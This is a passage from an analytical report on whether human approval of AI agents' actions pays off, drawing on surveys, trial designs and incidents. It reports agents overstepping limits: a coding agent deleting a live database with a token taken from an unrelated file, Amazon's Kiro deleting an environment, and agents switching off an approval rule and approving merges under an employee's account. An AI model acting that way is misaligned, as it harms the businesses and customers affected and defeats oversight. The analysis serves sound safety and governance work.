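Even a complete set of approval records can be misleading. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) analysed 786 merged pull requests at Bashi AI, a financial software startup where Manji is the technical lead. After the team began enforcing a rule that someone other than the author must approve each change, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours.

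The records do not show that the rule caused the increase of almost 21 hours per change, because merges also rose from 45 to 129 a week, the team changed its testing system, and one week included a large backlog. Manji does not attribute either increase to the approval rule. The records also do not measure how many hours reviewers worked, so they cannot show the cost of review.

While the approval rule was fully enforced, all 263 merges into the main code had a valid approval. For 71 of them, the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. During an earlier emergency, agents had also switched the rule off for individual merges. A company that lets agents use employees' accounts therefore cannot tell from its logs how much human review took place.

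The two engineers on the team said review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly found that extra checks helped only when they produced relevant evidence. One of the engineers saw little value in re-approving a change after an update that didn't alter it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that, at a larger company, each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests and more approvals came without comment. The queue models predict this for busy reviewers, although a reviewer can read carefully and still approve without comment.

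Some companies have removed the human reviewer from part of the work. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that an automated system approves over 19% of its pull requests with no human review. In a pilot of just over 100 pull requests, the 75th-percentile wait for approval became 6 to 16 times shorter, and none of the changes had to be reversed. However, the system does not approve large changes, so the pilot covered easier cases. Intercom normally reverses about 0.5% of AI-written changes to its back-end code. At that rate, a pilot of this size would have no reversals about 59% of the time, so it provides little evidence about safety.

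Across the company, downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while releases doubled. In contrast, *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, from the software company Honeycomb, reports that Honeycomb's output rose to about 2.5 times its earlier level and its incidents to 2.9 times, even though people still reviewed its autonomous agent's work. The two companies measured different things and changed much else at the same time, so comparing them cannot show which approach to review is safer. Honeycomb says it could not separate the causes without a controlled experiment.

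### What a company would have to randomise

To learn what its approval step does, a company has to choose at random which work goes through it. If the manufacturer randomised individual payments, as Sawarni and colleagues did with tool calls, it could measure how reviewing a payment changes its outcome. But sending only half the payments to review would also shorten the queue and leave the reviewer less tired. To measure those effects, the manufacturer would have to randomise whole weeks or teams.

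The manufacturer could start with payments below $10,000 to established suppliers whose bank details have not changed. Over 26 weeks, it would randomly assign 13 weeks to human approval and 13 to an automated check, clearing the queue before each switch. It would then compare reviewers' hours, late fees, lost discounts and finished work. It should compare weeks by the rule it assigned, even if some employees ignored it, because employees who bypass review are unlikely to be typical.

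Such a trial need not be expensive. Skipping human review of about 6,000 payments would save about $9,000, at $1.50 per review. If one payment in 10,000 is bad and none exceeds $10,000, the expected loss is at most $6,000, even if the automated check catches nothing. The manufacturer would continue to review large payments and changes of bank details.

The trial would be too small to measure rare losses. If one payment in 10,000 is bad, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 payments in each group, or some 25 years of data, to reliably detect a 60% reduction. Planting false invoices would solve part of this problem, because about 20 in each group, spread across several reviewers, would usually be enough to distinguish a 60% catch rate from 13.6%.

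A vendor with many customers could measure harm more directly. Anthropic could have made auto mode the default for a random half of accounts for a few weeks and let users switch. Graders who did not know the mode could then have reviewed a random sample of sessions from each half, instead of flagged ones, and Anthropic could have compared the two halves regardless of who switched. That would have shown how the new default changed both output and harm, without the differences between users that complicate the published comparisons.

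## Surveys of companies and workers on approval and delay

Few companies are likely to run such a trial, so surveys provide much of the evidence on delay. They cover far more workplaces than any one company's records, but they depend on what people remember and choose to report. The longest series on approval comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that became part of Google Cloud in 2018. It surveys software workers about how their teams approve and release changes, then looks for practices associated with better results.

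DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) used almost 1,000 responses from that year and more than 31,000 over six years. Respondents used four measures to rate the main application they worked on.

| Measure | What it records | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Time from finishing a code change to running it in the live system | Less than a day | One to six months |
| Deployment frequency | How often the team releases changes | Several times a day | Once every one to six months |
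| Restore time | Time to repair a fault that affects users | Less than an hour | A week to a month |
| Change failure rate | Share of changes that harm the service and need a fix | 0–15% | 46–60% |

DORA sorted the teams into four groups by their answers, from elite performers (20%) to low performers (12%).

### Approval by people outside the team

Many companies send significant software changes for approval to a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team that wrote the change. In DORA's survey, respondents at these companies were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA also found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with a lower failure rate, although the usual argument for these boards is that they make releases safer.

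The first result is less dramatic than it sounds. If half of the respondents worked under outside approval, about 17% of that half would be low performers, compared with 7% of the others. Two of the four measures also concern speed, so a board that only delayed changes would push a team towards the bottom group even if the team's releases were just as reliable.

The failure-rate result matters more for the case for approval, but the survey could easily have missed a real benefit. DORA reports failure rates in wide bands, and a team whose approval board cut its rate from 12% to 6% would stay in the same band. The measure also counts a brief slowdown and a two-day outage as one failure each. A board that prevented only the worst outages would barely change the rate, even though preventing rare, large losses is the main reason to have an approval step.

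The data are also correlational, and poor performance could lead to approvals rather than result from them. DORA notes that companies often add approvals after problems with releases, so failing teams would have more approvals even if the approvals did no harm. Company size could produce the same pattern, because organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse in 2019 and tend to have both heavier controls and more entangled software.

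DORA still recommends that someone other than the author approve every change. It says this should be a teammate who reviews the change during development, because people far removed from it may not understand what it will do. Automated tests should catch routine faults, and risky changes should get extra scrutiny. For the manufacturer, the equivalent would be to have an accountant who knows the suppliers, rather than a monthly risk committee, review the invoice agent's exceptions.

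Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. This is also only a correlation, but the manufacturer could easily act on it by publishing its thresholds and a maximum waiting time, without removing any reviews.

### Why more approvals can lead to larger releases

DORA also tested an explanation for how approval could make releases riskier. If approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them together, so each release has a greater effect on the live system and is more likely to fail. The survey data supported this explanation.

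Suppose a team makes 80 changes a month and 2% of them contain a serious fault. The team can release each change separately or wait for a monthly board meeting.

| | 80 separate releases | One monthly release, no faults caught | One monthly release, board catches half the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes that reach users each month | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Share of releases that fail | 2% | 80% | 55% |
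| Failed releases each month | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Changes to search after a failure | 1 | 80 | About 80 |

A team that releases changes one at a time knows which one to undo when something fails, but after a failed monthly release it has to search about 80 changes. If it withdraws the whole release, users lose the good changes too. Changes that work separately can also fail in combination, and 80 changes form 3,160 pairs.

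The board in the last column stops half of the faults. But a respondent who counted each release as one change would report a failure rate of 55%, compared with 2% for the team with no board. The survey results might therefore not show the benefit of a board that catches many faults.

The board's value depends on how long repairs take. In this example, it reduces failed releases from 1.6 a month to 0.55, so total downtime falls unless each failure lasts about three times as long. That could easily happen, as restore times in the survey ranged from under an hour to several weeks. Boards are surely not the only cause of slow repairs, though. The average change also waits about two weeks for the monthly meeting.

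The argument applies only weakly to supplier payments. If a reviewer finds one bad payment in a weekly batch of 500, the company can remove it and send the other 499. Changes to the invoice agent's instructions and software are more like the changes in the survey because they can interact, so the manufacturer should probably approve them one at a time.

### Faster code and the cost of checking it

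All of those results concern changes made by people. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in June and July, 90% of whom used AI at work. People who used AI more reported that their teams delivered more changes, but also that more releases failed or needed unplanned repairs. The year before, heavier AI use was associated with slower and less stable delivery. Nathen Harvey, who leads the research, told TechTarget that the 2025 gains were "not a huge improvement".

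DORA checked whether instability did less damage where people used AI more, since teams might accept more faults if AI also let them make repairs faster. It found no sign of less damage, and unstable releases were still associated with worse products and more burnout.

The survey compared levels of AI use rather than levels of approval, so it cannot show whether stricter approval would have prevented the instability. It also provides little evidence about agents, because 61% of respondents in mid-2025 had never let AI work with little supervision and make changes on its own, and agents have become far more capable since then.

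Self-reports about AI can also be badly wrong. DORA cites an experiment by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in which AI tools slowed developers by 19% but the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. Those tools are now old, but the gap between what developers believed and what METR measured is a reason to be careful with every survey of this kind.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) builds a financial model on the 2025 results. It predicts that productivity will fall temporarily when a company adopts AI, partly because developers have to check more code (which it calls the "verification tax") and partly because testing and change approval have to handle more work. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* (March 2026) quotes a developer who spends less time writing code and more time "babysitting the AI".

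In the model's sample calculation, a company goes from 50 releases a year to 56, and its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. Each failure lasts four hours and costs $100,000 an hour, so annual downtime costs rise from $1 million to $1.344 million. InfoQ (2026) highlighted this $344,000 increase. The additional releases would add $120,000 at the old failure rate, and the higher rate adds the other $224,000. Checks that brought the rate back to 5% would be worth up to $4,000 per release, enough to pay a $90-an-hour reviewer for 44 hours.

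The calculation also gives a dollar value for delay. In the model, six extra features a year bring in almost $1 million in revenue, or about $165,000 each. If each feature is one release, checks that restored the old failure rate but led to one fewer feature a year would save $244,000 in downtime. The company would still come out ahead if the reviewers cost less than $79,000. With two fewer features, it would lose $330,000 in revenue to save $264,000 in downtime. DORA describes its numbers as highly uncertain and wants companies to replace them with their own.

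Developers cite other sources of delay more often than review. In a 2026 survey of 1,155 developers and 405 technology leaders by the software company Atlassian, reported in IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian*, 29% named reviewing or managing AI-written code as a source of friction, while 51% named searching for information and 50% named meetings. Nearly half of the developers (49%) spent four or more hours a week managing AI tools, but that includes much more than approvals. Atlassian warns that its data are self-reported and do not prove causation.

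### Workers who oversee AI

The queue models and the experiment on Claude Code suggest that reviewers get worse as requests accumulate. BCG asked 1,488 US workers at large companies how such oversight feels. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, describes the survey and uses "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or supervising AI too intensively.

According to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Workers who reported brain fry also reported 39% more major errors than those who did not, and 34% of them intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of those without brain fry.

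These comparisons do not show that oversight caused the harm. Companies may assign the most oversight work to people whose jobs are already demanding. Someone who is exhausted for other reasons may find the same work harder, and someone who wants to leave may describe every part of the job more negatively. Oversight in this survey also included tasks such as reading and interpreting AI-written text, which differs from approving or refusing an agent's actions.

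If the results were entirely causal, the extra turnover would raise the cost of a one-minute review from $1.50 to roughly $1.57. This estimate assumes that a reviewer costs $90 an hour, or about $180,000 a year, and that replacing one costs half the annual amount. It also assumes that every reviewer has brain fry and that everyone who intends to leave does so within a year. The extra nine departures per 100 reviewers would then add about $8,100 a year per reviewer.

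The errors could cost more. If a reviewer who normally misses 10% of bad payments missed 39% more, the catch rate would fall from 90% to about 86%. For the manufacturer's average payment, which has an expected loss of $5.00, each review would prevent about 20 cents less in losses. This estimate may be too low, because people can report only the errors they notice, and a reviewer who approves a false invoice may not hear about it for months.

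Rogelberg also reports that the researchers warn brain fry could cost companies millions of dollars. They cite a 2018 estimate by Gartner, a research firm, that poor decisions cost $150 million a year at a company with $5 billion in revenue. That estimate covers poor decisions in general, and the survey did not measure what share of them comes from supervising AI.

Brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support. Training may help, but well-run companies probably offer more of it and also have less exhausted staff. BCG advises companies on introducing AI, so it has an interest in concluding that they should redesign jobs rather than use less AI. A company could test the claim at little expense by limiting daily reviews for a randomly chosen half of its reviewers, then comparing the two groups' fatigue and the share of planted errors they catch.

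### How many companies have mature controls

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for a report published in January 2026. Only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents, while 74% expected to use agents at least moderately by 2027. Even if the 74% includes all of the 21%, at least 53% expected at least moderate use but did not yet have a mature governance model.

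The 21% refers to mature governance, which Deloitte describes as clear limits on which decisions need human approval, real-time monitoring and complete records of what agents do. It is not the share of companies with approval steps, because a company that has a person approve every payment but keeps poor records might reasonably call its governance immature. The answers are also the leaders' own opinions, so two companies with identical controls could rate themselves differently.

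A 2026 survey by PagerDuty, which sells software for managing technical incidents, asked about a requirement closer to an approval step. According to Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute*, 44% of the organisations required human involvement when AI repairs a fault that directly affects customers. This suggests that human control over consequential actions is common but far from universal.

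### What companies say holds them back

The Rubrik executive who met with 180 companies blamed security and governance. But Express Computer's *AI has outpaced how engineering organisations measure developer productivity* reports that 26% of 700 engineers and managers named measuring AI's effect on productivity as their biggest challenge, in a survey by Harness, which sells software for measuring engineering work.

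Rubrik sells security and Harness sells measurement, so the leading problem in each survey is one the sponsor offers to solve. The answers may still be true, but a sponsor chooses whom to ask, which answers to offer and which results to announce, and each choice can favour its product.

A survey by Perforce (2026), which sells tools for managing and auditing software development, shows why such results need discounting. It covered 820 technology professionals and sorted their organisations by maturity. AI was part of the development process at 72% of the most mature organisations and 18% of the least mature. Anjali Arora, Perforce's chief technology officer, concluded that organisations focused on control, auditability and governance are the ones that succeed in expanding AI.

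This only weakly supports the claim that control lets companies use more AI. A rich company with good engineers may have both better controls and more AI, and respondents who are proud of their company may rate it highly on both. Perforce also defined maturity itself and had a commercial interest in this result. Its finding that only 39% had fully automated audit trails is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on a causal claim, though a large gap in controls also helps Perforce's sales.

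Results that go against a sponsor's interest deserve more weight. Atlassian sells AI features, yet it reported that the share of developers who save at least ten hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year. But the most common complaint in the same report was trouble finding information, which Atlassian's products are meant to fix.

### Why small firms do not use AI

Government statistical agencies have no product to sell, and their surveys include companies with no interest in AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, found that the most common reason for not using AI was that it did not apply to the business. About nine in ten US employers have fewer than 20 workers, so this result mostly describes small firms.

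Among the other reasons, 57% of companies in a 2020 Ipsos survey for the European Commission cited difficulty hiring people with the right skills as an obstacle, and 52% cited the cost of adoption. Liability for damage was an obstacle for 33%, and regulation for 29%. Across the two surveys, lack of need ranks first among firms' reasons for not using AI, followed by skills and cost, with regulation some way behind.

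That order differs from the industry surveys' findings largely because the surveys sampled different people. Everyone in Deloitte's sample already worked on an AI programme. They had found a use for AI and dealt with at least some of the cost, so governance was one of their remaining problems. A shop owner who sees no use for an agent has no reason to worry about who approves its actions.

The official results therefore cast doubt on the idea that approval rules are the main reason most small firms do not use AI. They do not refute the complaint that ACT | The App Association made to NIST, which concerns small software developers that want to build and sell agents. Both surveys also predate the current generation of agents and the EU AI Act, and firms have found many more uses for AI since. As AI becomes relevant to more firms, skills, cost and regulation will probably account for more of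 the remaining reluctance to use it. A better test of the complaint would be to ask small firms that tried an agent and gave it up what each approval, log and audit had cost them.

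## Reported losses from agents that acted without effective checks

Individual cases show more than surveys of companies do about the losses from having too few controls. The surveys cover the burden of controls, while founders, vendors and regulators sometimes publish detailed accounts after something goes wrong. Readers can also use these accounts to test the claim that a single unchecked action can cost more than years of review.

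### The PocketOS database

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a programming agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It took an access token from an unrelated file and sent the command to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database and its backups, which were stored on the same volume.

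The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the provider later recovered all the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane confirmed the recovery, and puts the disruption at 30 hours.

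Crane gives no dollar figure. If 100 rental firms each spent ten hours on emergency work at $30 an hour, they would have lost a total of $30,000 in staff time, none of which would appear in PocketOS's accounts.

An ordinary approval prompt might not have prevented the deletion. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, nothing showed that it held live data, and the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Crane wants a stronger approval step that the agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message or a box where a person types the volume's name. This would probably have stopped the deletion, since nobody at PocketOS had asked to delete anything. It would add about a minute to each deletion.

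Narrower permissions would also have helped. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but admits that its setup process made the broadest kind easiest to create. A token limited to the staging environment would have stopped the agent. But a token for managing the live site's domains would have needed access to the live project, and Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations.

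The cheapest fix was to delay deletion. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours when they were deleted through its dashboard, but commands sent directly to its servers took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway applied the delay to those commands too. At a hypothetical storage price of 20 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a deleted 100-gigabyte volume for two days costs about $1.30, slightly less than a one-minute review. The delay helps even if nobody notices the danger beforehand, but someone must notice the deletion within 48 hours, and the service stays down until they do.

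Railway had a warning in *Postgress volume lost*, a support forum thread in which another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent because the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

### The AWS Kiro interruption

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an approval step, but it did not operate. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in mid-December 2025 engineers let Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption.

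Amazon disputes the event's cause and importance. It blames a misconfigured role, meaning a set of access rights, and says a person or any other tool with the same role could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions. That service, Cost Explorer, shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and it denies the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage.

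By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. But *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". According to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon's AWS*, the agent inherited those permissions, so its action never triggered the usual approval by several people. Amazon is probably right that correct permissions would have prevented the interruption, but they would have done so partly by making the agent wait for a person's approval.

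Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Suppose a second engineer spends five minutes on each request, at a cost of $7.50, and catches 60% of the harmful ones. Suppose also that an interruption like this one takes two engineers 13 hours to repair, at a cost of $2,340 in staff time. Review then saves money if more than about one request in 190 would otherwise cause such an interruption. That could well be true of requests to delete a live environment, but probably not of routine changes.

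### Amazon's retail outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's shopping site had much more serious problems a few months later. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. One lasted six hours and locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices. More than 22,000 users reported problems to an outage tracker, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*.

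The Financial Times obtained an internal Amazon briefing that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the causes. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site, reportedly told staff about a new rule that, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change. Roytburg reports that the newspaper saw two versions of the briefing and that the later one no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes.

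Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company also denies reports that engineers who work with AI tools face new approval requirements.

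Amazon does seem to have tightened review. Roytburg cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, under which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. These reports are compatible with Amazon's denial if the reset covered all changes to those systems, whether or not AI had helped to write them. It is unclear whether the narrower rule about senior engineers ever took effect.

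Neither Amazon nor the news reports give figures on how tighter review affected release times or outages. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading anyway. If the site averaged one severe incident a week, about 2% of weeks would have four or more by chance alone, and the following week would usually be much better even if Amazon had changed nothing.

If engineers make ten changes a week to each of the 335 systems, and the extra review of each change takes 20 minutes at $90 an hour, the reset would cost roughly $1.3 million over 90 days, not counting delay. At $100,000 per hour of downtime, the figure in DORA's sample calculation, the reviews would have to prevent about two six-hour outages to cover that cost. Downtime surely costs Amazon far more per hour, so preventing one outage would probably be enough.

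It is less certain that another reviewer would have prevented the incident that did involve AI. A person had already accepted the AI tool's advice before it affected the live system. A senior engineer might have known that the wiki was out of date, or might have trusted it too. Amazon's own explanation points to a different control, which is to limit how much of the site one change can affect. For example, a company can release a change to a small share of its servers first, which slows releases a little but limits the damage from mistakes that every reviewer misses.

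### Knight Capital and the price of automatic limits

Automated trading produced a much larger loss before AI agents existed. In late July 2012, the US broker Knight Capital incorrectly installed new code in the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges. According to the US securities regulator (SEC, 2013), this triggered a defective old function that could not detect when an order had been filled. After the market opened on 1 August, the software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

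Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. It lost more than $460 million. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* adds that investors saved the firm from bankruptcy and that it later merged with a competitor, Getco.

Nobody could have approved these orders one at a time, because the software sent almost 1,500 a second. A person could have helped by checking the new code before its release, but the SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls over this step. Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that morning that identified an error, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

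Automatic limits would have worked much better. The SEC said Knight should have compared the orders leaving the software with those entering it, and linked the account to a limit on the firm's total exposure. If the loss grew at a steady rate, a control that stopped trading after one minute would have kept it to about $10 million.

The SEC had already estimated the cost of such controls in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which required brokers with direct access to exchanges to check orders automatically before sending them. The agency expected the average broker to spend about $83,200 on setup and $82,100 a year after that, or $114.4 million initially and $112.9 million a year across 1,375 brokers. A broker that had to build its system from scratch would pay about $303,000 at the start.

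Several firms told the SEC that these estimates were far too low. One expected to spend $500,000 to $1 million a year on technology alone, and another more than $2 million. The SEC kept its figures, arguing that most brokers already had much of what the rule required, which pulled the average down. It accepted that the checks would slow trading slightly and could cost small and medium-sized brokers a larger share of their revenue.

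| | SEC estimate | Highest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost per broker | $82,100 | $2 million |
| Yearly chance of a $460 million loss at which the controls pay | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 230 |
| Losses of that size the whole industry would have to avoid | One every four years | Six a year |

The last two rows assume that the controls prevent the whole loss. The right-hand column is an extreme case, since a firm that objects to a rule probably has higher costs than most. For one large broker, the controls look worthwhile at either price, because a 1 in 230 chance of ruin each year is plausible in a business that sends orders this quickly. Whether they are worthwhile for the industry as a whole depends on which cost estimate is right.

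Later estimates do not settle this. In the SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Extension* (2025), the number of brokers covered has fallen to 500 and the yearly cost is about $92,000 each. But the estimate for hardware and software is still the 2010 figure of $20,500 per broker, which suggests nobody has measured it again.

The rule was also in force when Knight failed. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it, in the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had risk controls, but its reviews mostly checked that those controls worked as intended and gave too little attention to what would happen if the trading software malfunctioned.

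### The Binance theft

The largest recent loss connected with a company's AI tool is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The theft shows how much a company can lose when software has the authority to move money, but it is little evidence of how often agents make mistakes, because it began with an attack by outsiders.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises Binance's first incident report. In September, the attackers posed as recruiters and persuaded an employee to download a coding assignment that infected his work computer. On 20 October, they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices. One of the devices had permission to deploy containers, which are software packages that run on a company's servers. Nine days later, the attackers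 used stolen credentials to deploy their own container and ran a script that started the theft.

The thieves moved most of the assets in about 20 minutes, according to KBC's *AI could increase cyber-heists, experts warn*. Binance promised to cover customers' losses, but customers could not withdraw their money for several days. The company says it has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion and replenished 98% of the affected assets. The 98% figure does not mean it recovered that share of the stolen money. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz report in *Cyber Heist* that the thieves had already moved $2.4 billion beyond the reach of any company that could freeze it.

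Experts disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance hack. In The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi said there was no sign of AI in the attack and blamed the compromise of software with permission to sign withdrawals. He spoke before Binance published its report, which lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, as quoted in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the hijacked tool the new element. But UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* reports his view that the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permissions, did not require a language model.

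Segal's account fits the published facts best. The tool helped the attackers get from one machine to two others, which may have been essential or may only have saved them time. Binance has not said publicly what the tool was allowed to do or whether anyone had to approve its actions. The theft is therefore good evidence for restricting what internal AI tools can reach, but it does little to show that an approval step on those tools would have saved $6.3 billion.

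Other controls would have been more likely to work. If the permission to deploy containers had expired after a day, the attackers would have had to request it again, giving someone else a chance to notice. Binance could also have required a second person to approve any new software that could reach the signing system. Such deployments are presumably much rarer than withdrawals, so the reviews would have taken little time.

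A person can still approve the wrong thing. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz write that in February 2025 hackers stole $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, after tricking its chief executive into authorising what looked like a routine transaction. The approval step operated as designed, but, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the information on the screen limited how good the decision could be.

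An automatic cap on withdrawals would not depend on anyone's judgment. The Binance thieves took an average of about $315 million a minute over those 20 minutes. A cap that halted all transfers after $500 million would have prevented about 92% of the loss, if the attackers could not switch it off. It would also harm customers by stopping withdrawals during a genuine rush, when they most want their money. The cap would have to apply inside the signing system itself, because the attackers kept some ability to transfer funds after Binance halted withdrawals, according to Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack*.

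### Collections of incidents

Several groups collect cases like these, but their totals may not be suitable as the missing numbers in the break-even rule. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) describe one such collection in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, written for the data security company Cyera. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, research, the security press and online forums. An AI model filtered and sorted the records, and the research team reviewed the results. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system did harm without an outside attacker.

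The details need some caution. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev do not say so. Halamish and Tokarev also include the exposure of customer records held by a Sears chatbot, though they attribute it to misconfigured storage or access controls rather than to an agent's actions. They write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, which contradicts Railway's account.

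Only 19 cases involve what Halamish and Tokarev call financial harm, and they give dollar amounts for just a handful. Three are bills of $47,000 each from agents stuck in loops, and because the sums are identical, these may be versions of one story. Another agent spent $4,200 in three hours. The 65 cases of deleted data or code are the largest group of damaging incidents, but the cost of a deletion depends on backups, staff time and lost customers, and companies rarely publish those details.

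An average of these figures would not help the manufacturer decide how much to spend on checking its invoice agent. The three $47,000 bills and the $4,200 one average about $36,000, but adding the Binance theft raises the average to $1.26 billion.

Public databases have similar problems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that draws on news articles and uses AI to summarise them. One entry, *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026), records a product launch in which nobody lost anything. Another, *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026), covers a trend rather than a single incident. These entries may help to spot risks, but it would be a mistake to count them as losses.

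The AI Incident Database groups press reports under the event they describe, which reduces double counting but brings in the reports' errors. Its entry on PocketOS includes Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which dates the deletion to Friday 25 April, although the 25th was a Saturday.

Frequency is even harder to estimate than average loss. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, and then a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of programming agents, which is plausible. But more agents would produce more incidents even if each agent became safer, and journalists and users may also have become more likely to report incidents.

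No one publishes a count of all the actions that agents take, so the rate of harmful actions can't be calculated from the reported incidents. If agents took a billion actions in the period, the 188 reported harmful ones would be about one in 5.3 million. But if only one harmful action in 1,000 became public, the true rate would be one in 5,300. For a $50,000 loss, the reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions breaks even at a rate of one in 30,000. Review would therefore lose money at the first rate and save much more than it costs at the second.

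Underreporting on that scale is possible. Halamish and Tokarev believe they see only a fraction of the problem, because companies can often fix a mistake quietly or never notice it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) surveyed companies instead of collecting public cases. According to Kiteworks' *AI Agents*, 65% of the organisations had at least one security incident involving an agent in the past year. Even if only 10,000 organisations worldwide used agents, that rate would mean 6,500 had an incident in one year, about 35 times Cyera's total for almost three years. However, a company that sells security for agents commissioned the survey, and the incidents it counted could range from a minor data exposure to a serious outage.

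The collections also leave out harmful actions that a reviewer stopped, since these rarely make news. They can show some of the ways missing or failed approval can cause harm, but not how often approval works.

### Which losses approval would have prevented

The cases are more useful for choosing between controls.

| Case | Would human approval have helped? | More reliable control | Main cost of that control |
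|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Probably, if the request had clearly named the live database | Delayed deletion and separate backups | Storage |
| AWS Kiro | Probably, if the existing step had operated | Correct permissions | Staff time to maintain them |
| Amazon's outdated wiki | Uncertain, as a person had already accepted the advice | Gradual release of changes | Slower releases |
| Knight Capital | Only before the code went live | Automatic limit on exposure | About $82,100 a year per broker, by the SEC's estimate |
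| Binance | Possibly, when the attackers deployed the container | Narrower permissions and a cap on withdrawals | Delays for customers |
| Agents stuck in costly loops | No | Spending limit | Some interrupted tasks |

An approval step would have had the best chance of preventing the losses at PocketOS and AWS, where an agent took one unusual, destructive step that nobody had asked for. In both cases, the agent's excessive permissions made that step possible. A company that restricts permissions before adding approval steps will have fewer requests to review, and the remaining ones will be easier to recognise as unusual.

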